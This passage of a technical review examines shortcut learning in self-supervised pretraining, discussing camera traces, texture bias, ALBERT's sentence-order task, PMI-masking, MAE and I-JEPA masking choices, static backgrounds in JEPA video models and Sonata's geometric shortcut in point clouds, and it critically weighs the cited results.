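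Self-supervised encoders may do better because their training uses strong augmentations, which caption training mostly lacks. In support of this, Ramos and colleagues trained a caption model with and without augmentations and found that augmentations reduced the traces. Comparisons between existing encoders are less clear because the encoders also differ in data and architecture. With the self-supervised MoCo-v3, 58.3% of the ten photographs most similar to a query came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not). The figure was about the same for SigLIP, a caption model (59.0%), lower for a vision transformer trained on labels (53.1%), and much higher for CLIP, another caption model (70.0%).

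A trace in the output also doesn't prove that the encoder used it as a shortcut during training. Captions rarely mention JPEG compression, so it isn't obvious how detecting it would help match images to captions. Photographs from one website may share both compression settings and a style of caption, or training may not have penalized the encoder for keeping the trace.

The same problem could arise with microscope slides in pathology. Hospitals stain tissue with dyes, and the shade depends on the laboratory and the scanner. Two crops of one slide share that shade, so an encoder could use it to match them. Distorting the colors would weaken this cue, but might also hide differences in staining that matter for diagnosis. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care in medical imaging because the choice of augmentations determines what the encoder treats as style. Ramos and colleagues'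 tests would be easy to adapt, with hospitals in place of cameras.

### Texture

Cropping and color distortion also leave much of an image's texture intact. Fu, Dong and Meng (2025) argue in *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning* that self-supervised encoders rely on texture, and do so more as training continues. They trained a masked autoencoder (MAE), which reconstructs hidden patches of an image, on ImageNet100. After 1,600 passes through the data, linear evaluation gave 70.30% accuracy on ordinary photographs but only 12.57% on copies with the texture and colors of other images.

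The gap is large, but texture may not be the only cause, because restyling an image can also make the object hard to recognize. Even when Fu and colleagues used restyled images for pretraining, accuracy on restyled test images peaked at 27.61%.

Their evidence that the encoder unlearns robust features late in training is weaker. Its accuracy on restyled images peaked at 13.23% after 1,000 passes and then fell by 0.66 points, and the table includes no measure of variation between runs. The encoder pretrained on restyled images fell further from its peak, by 1.40 points, even though it was tested on the kind of image it had trained on. A general effect of long training could explain both declines.

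Fu and colleagues' remedy, HyGDL, trains the encoder to give similar outputs for an image and a restyled copy. It treats what the two outputs have in common as content and the rest as style, and a decoder rebuilds both images from these parts. On PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, HyGDL averaged 58.13% on image types it had not trained on. An MAE with restyled training images reached 52.73%, so the added variety probably doesn't explain all of HyGDL's gain. Fu and colleagues also claim an improvement over an ordinary MAE, but their table has no result for one.

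Tests of HyGDL changed one part at a time to find what produced the gain. The results for a different loss and for a different decoder are identical to a hundredth of a point on all four kinds of images, so at least one set of results is probably a copying error.

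## Shortcuts in masked and latent prediction, since 2019

Removing color distortion reduced DINOv2's accuracy less when its training included masked prediction, the task of filling in hidden parts of an input. A color fringe or a random tag isn't enough to solve this task, because the model must predict the missing content rather than a label of a few bits. But neighboring parts of a text or photograph usually have a lot in common, so a model can often fill in a hidden piece from the pieces beside it and ignore everything else.

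The main defense against shortcuts is to choose carefully what to hide. Another is to predict a representation of the hidden part instead of its pixels or words, which reduces the pressure to learn fine detail. But in video, predicting representations has the same problem with static backgrounds as contrastive learning does.

### Next sentence or same topic?

The language model BERT, which made masked prediction popular, had a second pretext task, next-sentence prediction. The model received two passages and had to predict whether the second came directly after the first. It did in half of the examples, and in the rest the second passage came from a different document.

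In next-sentence prediction, a model judges whether one passage follows another, and the mismatched passages come from different documents. Such passages usually have different topics, so a model can tell that one about volcanoes and one about tax law don't belong together without following the text. Other researchers had already found the task's benefits unreliable and dropped it. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, conjectured that it was too easy because a model could solve it by topic, which the model largely learns anyway when it predicts missing words.

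ALBERT replaced next-sentence prediction with sentence-order prediction. Each example contains two consecutive passages from one document, swapped in some examples, and the model predicts whether they are in the right order. The topic is the same in either order, so the model can't use it to find the answer. The downstream score in the table is an average over five tests of language understanding.

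| Second task in training | Next-sentence accuracy (%) | Sentence-order accuracy (%) | Downstream average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 53.3 | 79.0 |
| Next sentence | 90.5 | 52.0 | 79.2 |
| Sentence order | 78.9 | 86.5 | 80.1 |

Lan and colleagues found that a model trained on next-sentence prediction was 90.5% accurate on that task but no better than chance at putting passages in order. They conclude that it had learned only to detect a change of topic.

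That is convincing for the model's answers but less so for its encoder. The model with no second task scored close to 50% on both tests, although predicting missing words should have taught it something about topics. This suggests that the researchers didn't train a new classifier for each test. If so, the 52.0% shows that the next-sentence output didn't depend on sentence order, but the encoder may still have represented it.

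Training on sentence order improved downstream results modestly. The gain was largest on tests that involve several sentences, such as RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions from English exams in China. Accuracy on RACE was 64.0% with sentence-order prediction, 62.3% with next-sentence prediction, and 61.7% with neither. On SST-2, a test on single sentences, next-sentence prediction did slightly better (91.1% to 90.3%).

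### Words that give each other away

A model trained to predict missing words can also take a shortcut, by using the visible parts of a word to fill in a hidden part. BERT splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and selects 15% of them at random for prediction. Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2020), in *PMI-Masking*, give the example of "eigenvalue" split into "e", "igen", "val" and "ue". If the program hides only "igen", the model can restore it from the other three tokens and ignore the rest of the sentence. If each token is selected independently with a 15% chance, the other three are hidden along with "igen" only 0.15³ ≈ 0.3% of the time.

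To test whether this matters, Levine and colleagues shrank the token vocabulary, which splits more words into pieces. They compared random masking with whole-word masking, which hides all the pieces of a word together. The scores are F1 (overlap with the correct answer) on SQuAD 2.0, a test of answering questions about a passage.

| Vocabulary | Tokens per word | Random tokens | Whole words |
|---|---|---|---|
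| 30,000 | 1.08 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.06 | 72.8 | 77.6 |

Splitting words also reduces how much text fits into the model's 512-token input, but this affects both kinds of masking equally. With the smallest vocabulary, random masking lost 6.5 points and whole-word masking only 2.1, so about two-thirds of random masking's loss came from the choice of which tokens to mask.

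With a normal vocabulary, few words are split, and whole-word masking gains little. Common phrases cause the same problem much more often, since "Kuala" gives away "Lumpur". Levine and colleagues therefore looked for groups of words that occur together more often than chance would predict. For two words, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w₁w₂) = log [ p(w₁w₂) / (p(w₁)p(w₂)) ],

where p is how often a word or pair occurs. Frequency alone would be a poor guide. "Book is" appears 34,772 times in their training text and "boolean algebra" only 849 times, but the second pair ranks far higher by PMI.

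The same formula can score longer groups of words too highly. Suppose "Kuala", "Lumpur" and "Kuala Lumpur" each have a probability of one in a million, "is" has a probability of one in 100, and "Kuala Lumpur is" has a probability of one in 100 million. Dividing the phrase's probability by the product of the three words' probabilities and taking the log gives log 1,000,000, although "is" follows the name exactly as often as chance predicts. The researchers instead try every way of splitting the group and keep the lowest score. Splitting it into "Kuala Lumpur" and "is" gives log 1 = 0, so the phrase is excluded.

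They built a list of 800,000 groups of two to five words, which covered about half of the training text, and hid all the words in a group together. The next table compares this with other kinds of masking after a million training steps. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about a single hidden token, so a perplexity of 3 is like choosing among three equally likely tokens. The downstream scores come from development data.

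| What the program hides | Perplexity | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | RACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 2.96 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Random spans of words | 4.30 | 80.3 | 68.6 |
| Word groups, simple formula | 7.35 | 81.3 | 69.7 |
| Word groups, lowest score over splits | 21.85 | 81.4 | 70.1 |

The worse a model was at predicting single tokens, the better it did on both downstream tests. But these models, like those in the jigsaw puzzle comparison, were trained on different tasks. A model that never had to restore "Lumpur" after "Kuala" had less practice at the easy cases that lower perplexity. The size of the perplexity difference isn't informative either, since perplexity tripled between the last two rows while F1 rose by 0.1.

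Random masking seems to slow training more than it harms the encoder. A model trained with masked word groups matched the final SQuAD score of one trained with masked random spans in about half as many steps. After 2.4 million steps on the same text, the random-span model had mostly caught up, with an F1 of 82.7 compared with 83.3. With more training text, the word-group model had a clearer lead on the test data, 84.9 to 83.3.

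### How much of a photograph to hide

Photographs are more repetitive than text. A hidden patch of sky looks like the sky around it, and a line that enters one side of a patch usually leaves on the other. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, argued that a model could therefore restore missing patches with little understanding of objects. They prevented this by hiding a much larger share of each image than the 15% of text that BERT hides.

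Their masked autoencoder (MAE) works as follows:

1. The program divides a photograph into 196 patches and removes 75% of them at random.
2. The encoder, a vision transformer, processes only the 49 patches that remain.
3. A smaller network, the decoder, receives the encoder's output and a placeholder for each missing patch, marked with its position, and predicts the missing pixels.
4. The loss is the squared error on the missing patches. After training, researchers discard the decoder.

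The high masking ratio leaves fewer hidden patches that a model can fill in by blending visible patches on two opposite sides. If 15% of patches were hidden at random, about 92% of hidden patches away from the image's edge would have such a pair, compared with only 12% if 75% were hidden. Neighbors still help at the higher ratio, since 68% of these hidden patches would touch at least one visible patch along a side, but the model has to extend a pattern outward instead of filling a gap.

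Linear evaluation accuracy on ImageNet rose steadily with the masking ratio, from 54.6% to a peak of 73.5% at a ratio of around 75%. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the whole encoder with labels, ratios from 40% to 80% all worked well. Low ratios therefore seem mainly to make useful features less accessible, and further training can largely compensate.

A high masking ratio may help for reasons besides removing neighbors. *How Mask Matters* (2022) points out that hiding most of an image also makes images of the same category look more alike. Two cars may differ in color and shape, but the few patches still visible might show similar tires. At extreme ratios such as 95%, even the category becomes hard to recognize, so the best ratio is a compromise. This explanation resembles the theory that color distortion helps by making two dogs look alike. A performance curve with a peak is consistent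 with both accounts.

The best masking ratio may also depend on the images. *WaveMAE* (2025) tested ratios of 60%, 75% and 90% on satellite data and found that 75% gave the most consistent results across downstream tasks, although 60% worked well for mapping burn scars.

### The shape of the mask

The arrangement of the hidden patches can make the task easier or harder, even at the same masking ratio. Kaiming He and colleagues compared random masking with removing large blocks and with a regular grid that keeps one patch in every four.

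| Mask | Share hidden (%) | Linear evaluation (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75 | 73.5 | 84.9 |
| Blocks | 50 | 72.3 | 83.9 |
| Blocks | 75 | 63.9 | 82.8 |
| Grid | 75 | 66.0 | 84.0 |

Masking in a grid produced a lower loss and sharper pictures than random masking, but a worse encoder. Two-thirds of the hidden patches in such a grid lie directly between two visible ones, compared with 12% under random masking, so blending neighbors works much more often. Masking large blocks also produced a worse encoder than random masking, but with a higher loss and blurrier pictures. Noroozi and Favaro's observation that a good task is neither simple nor ambiguous holds here too.

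Linear evaluation may exaggerate these differences. The gap between random and grid masking was 7.5 points with a frozen encoder but 0.9 after retraining. Retraining only the last of the encoder's 24 blocks raised the standard MAE's accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%, so the encoder already held much of the information in a form that a linear classifier couldn't extract.

The decoder's size matters for a similar reason. Linear evaluation gave 65.5% accuracy with a one-block decoder and 73.5% with an eight-block decoder, although the two encoders were almost equal after fine-tuning. Kaiming He and colleagues explain that the last layers before the pixels specialize in reconstruction. A larger decoder can handle this specialized processing, much as the projection head in SimCLR absorbs the effects of the contrastive loss.

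MAE has little need for color distortion. Adding color jitter to random cropping lowered its linear accuracy from 73.5% to 71.9%. MAE doesn't match views, so color can't serve as a shortcut for matching them, and the model needs the colors because it has to reproduce them.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

In latent prediction, the target is a vector that another encoder computes from the hidden part. If that encoder leaves out the exact texture of grass or gravel, the model doesn't have to predict it.

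I-JEPA, introduced by Assran, Duval and colleagues (2023) in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, learns from photographs by predicting vectors for hidden patches. A target encoder processes the whole image and produces a vector for each patch. A context encoder processes only the visible patches. A third network, the predictor, predicts the hidden patches' vectors from their positions and the context encoder's output. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted vectors and the target encoder's vectors. As in BYOL, the target encoder's weights slowly follow those of the context encoder.

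By default, the program picks four target blocks, each covering 15% to 20% of the image. The context is one large block with the targets cut out, which leaves about a quarter of all patches. Assran and colleagues compared this masking scheme with others by training a linear classifier on 1% of ImageNet's labels, or 12 to 13 images per category.

| What the model predicts | What it sees | Accuracy (%) |
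|---|---|---|
| Four medium-sized blocks | Scattered remainder, about 25% of patches | 54.2 |
| Three quadrants | The fourth quadrant | 15.5 |
| One block of 60% | The remaining 40% | 20.2 |
| Random patches, 60% in total | The remaining 40% | 17.6 |

Random masking, which was best for MAE, did very badly here. One likely reason is that the target encoder sees the whole image, so the vectors for adjacent patches share a lot of information. A model can then predict a hidden patch's vector from the visible patch next to it more easily than it could predict the pixels. Predicting three quadrants from one may fail because it is too hard. The table can't confirm either explanation, because the amount, number and shape of the hidden pieces all differ between rows.

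Replacing the target vectors with pixels lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 40.7% in a larger model, even with longer training. But pixel prediction isn't always so much worse. When the researchers could choose between linear evaluation and retraining, an MAE of the same size reached 67.1% with the same share of labels, and I-JEPA reached 69.4%.

Latent prediction also keeps some information that view-matching methods lose. A linear model estimated distances in rendered scenes with 72.4% accuracy from the output of either I-JEPA or MAE, compared with 62.8% for iBOT and 53.4% for DINO, which both match augmented views. The view-matching methods were better at recognizing species, where iBOT reached 57.3% and I-JEPA 47.6%.

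Assran and colleagues trained a separate network to turn I-JEPA's predictions into pictures so they could see what the predictions contained. When the network generated several pictures from the same prediction, an object part such as a bird's back kept the right pose, while fine detail and background varied. The predictions apparently didn't specify the background, probably because the visible patches don't determine it.

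### Large features and predictable features

In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024), Balestriero and LeCun studied how a pixel loss's bias toward features that change many pixels affects what a network learns. They split images into the components that account for most of the variation in pixel values and those that account for little. A classifier trained only on the low-variance components still recognized objects, and did better than one trained on the high-variance components. An autoencoder first learns to reproduce the high-variance components, which are enough to make a picture look convincing, and learns the components most useful for recognizing objects only much later.

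This could explain why MAE's linear accuracy was still rising after 1,600 passes through ImageNet. Two of He and colleagues' other experiments suggest the same thing, though their effects are small. Predicting only the 96 highest-variance components of each patch lowered linear accuracy from 73.5% to 72.3%. Rescaling each target patch to the same mean and standard deviation, which removes differences in brightness and contrast, raised it from 73.5% to 73.9%.

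*Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025), by Van Assel and others, mathematically compares latent prediction with reconstruction and suggests that latent prediction should do better when irrelevant features are strong.

A toy example shows why the two losses lead encoders to learn different features. Suppose an encoder can output only one number, and images vary in background brightness (variance 9) and object position (variance 1). An autoencoder would have an error of 1 if it stored the brightness and 9 if it stored the position, so it learns to store the brightness.

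In latent prediction, a rule against collapse typically keeps the variance of the output fixed, say at 1, whichever feature it represents. The smallest possible error of a linear prediction is then

1 − ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between the feature's value in the visible part and its value in the target. If ρ is 0.5 for the background and 0.9 for the object, the errors are 0.75 and 0.19, and the encoder does better with the object even though it varies less. But if the background is identical in both parts, ρ is 1 and its error is zero. No other feature can beat that.

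### Backgrounds that never change

A fixed camera produces such a background. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) tested latent prediction on 17-frame videos of a single moving dot. The model received the first frame and the dot's movements between frames, called actions, and had to predict the representations of all later frames. The researchers then trained a linear model to read the dot's position from those predictions.

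They added a distracting background of either random noise or CIFAR-10 photographs. The background either changed with every frame or stayed fixed within each video but differed between videos. They tested two latent prediction methods, one with a contrastive loss and one with VICReg, which uses no negatives. For comparison, they trained a model to reconstruct the pixels.

Both latent methods located the dot well when the background changed in every frame but failed when it was fixed, even with settings tuned separately for each kind and strength of noise. Reconstruction worked with fixed backgrounds until the noise exceeded 1.5 times the dot's brightness. Adding a second, stationary dot caused a similar failure in the latent methods, so the problem isn't specific to noise.

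Sobal and colleagues explain the result with an encoder that simply copies values of the fixed noise. With VICReg, all three parts of its loss are then zero:

- The prediction error is zero because the copied values are the same in every frame.
- The variance term, which penalizes outputs that vary too little across videos, is zero if the noise is strong enough.
- The covariance term, which penalizes outputs that duplicate one another, is zero because the noise values are independent.

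This proves that the loss permits the shortcut, but not that the loss favors it. The dot's position is just as predictable in this test, since the model can add the known action to the old position. *H-JEPA* (2026) argues more generally that finding a useless encoder with zero loss doesn't show which encoders the objective favors. It also notes that the original argument assumes Gaussian noise and a predictor that leaves its input unchanged, and it aims to prove a stronger version without these assumptions.

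The number of outputs may favor encoding the noise over the dot. The covariance term rewards an encoder for putting different information in each output. A noisy background supplies hundreds of independent values to copy, while the dot has only two coordinates. An encoder could fill more outputs with complicated functions of those coordinates, but these are harder to learn.

More recent work suggests that the problem isn't limited to toy videos. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) tested two contrastive predictive architectures on simulated and experimental data, and both failed in a similar way on slow noise. According to the paper, such noise satisfies both demands of the loss because it differs between recordings, which makes them easier to tell apart, and persists within each one, which makes the future easy to predict.

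Several remedies are possible, but each has a drawback. Feeding the model the differences between frames removes a fixed background, but Sobal and colleagues warn that the background may be useful. Taking negatives from the same video would make the background useless for matching, but Robinson and colleagues' second proposition implies that the encoder might then discard it.

A third option is inverse dynamics, in which the model predicts the action from the representations of two consecutive frames. An encoder whose output never changes within a video can't do this. In the dot experiments, inverse dynamics alone worked with every kind of background, but it learned only what the actions controlled and missed other dots that mattered. *H-JEPA* therefore adds inverse dynamics to latent prediction. Distractions that move predictably, such as a clock or a fan, remain difficult because the paper's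 analysis can't separate them from a static background.

### Surface geometry in point clouds

Masking assumes that the answer can be removed from the input, but in a 3D scan part of the answer is very hard to remove. A scanner records a room as a point cloud, a set of points on the room's surfaces, each with three coordinates and usually a color. A point's color can be hidden, but the network needs the coordinates to know which points are neighbors, and the coordinates also show the shape of the surface.

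Wu, DeTone and colleagues (2025), in *Sonata*, call this the geometric shortcut. They noticed that the training loss of earlier methods quickly fell to a low level, which suggested that the task was too easy. They picked a point on the arm of a sofa and looked for points with similar representations. These points lay on surfaces facing the same way with one earlier method, at the same height with another, Masked Scene Contrast, and on the arms of sofas with Sonata.

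The image models MAE and I-JEPA also receive the positions of hidden patches. But these positions form the same grid in every photograph, so they contain no information about what a particular photograph shows. This is why Wu and colleagues consider the shortcut unique to 3D data.

Sonata uses a student and a teacher network, as DINOv2 does, and adds several repairs:

- It removes the decoder that earlier methods used to produce a vector for every original point. The loss then applies to coarser groups of points, where fine surface detail is less visible.
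- It shifts masked points at random by about a centimeter, twice as far as other points.
- It starts with small masks covering 30% of the scene and increases them to 70% early in training, so that the network first learns to use color and other features while they are easy to use.

Removing the decoder had by far the largest effect, raising the linear evaluation score on ScanNet from 20.7 to 60.4. ScanNet is a collection of scanned rooms with 20 labeled categories, and the score is mean intersection over union, which measures how well predicted regions overlap with the true ones. The next table compares the finished model, trained on about 140,000 scenes, with the best earlier method.

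| Pretraining | Frozen encoder, linear classifier | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.6 |
| Masked Scene Contrast | 21.8 | 78.2 |
| Sonata | 72.5 | 79.4 |

For comparison, DINOv2 image features projected onto the same points scored 63.1. Combining Sonata with a later version of DINOv2 gave 76.4, so the two encoders had learned partly different things.

The improvement with a frozen encoder is very large, but it is uncertain how much of it comes from blocking the shortcut. Removing the decoder also increased the size of each point's vector from 96 numbers to 512, which gives a linear classifier more features to use. Wu and colleagues present the shortcut as a hypothesis, and the similarity maps show only one point in one scene. A more direct test would measure how well surface direction and height can be predicted from the encoder's output before and after each repair.

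Retraining the whole network with labels reduced Sonata's lead over the earlier method to 1.2 points. Pretraining still helped a lot when labels were scarce. With 1% of the ScanNet scenes, Sonata scored 45.3 after retraining, while the same network without pretraining scored 25.8.

Sonata retained geometric information. In a separate experiment, a decoder trained on its frozen output could rebuild the surfaces of a room. The repairs seem to have made the encoder learn about objects as well as surfaces. This is a better outcome than that of the color repairs of the 2010s, which often removed color information along with the shortcut.

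### Pretext tasks as rewards

Jigsaw puzzles and rotation can also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers. A vision-language model could receive a shuffled photograph, state the right order of the tiles in words, and earn a reward if a program confirms it. It would earn the same reward whether it recognized the objects or matched lines across the cuts. Noroozi and Favaro's experiment of adding gaps between the tiles would transfer easily to this setting. If the gaps sharply lowered the model's accuracy, it had probably been relying on the edges, and a test on other visual questions would show whether that mattered.
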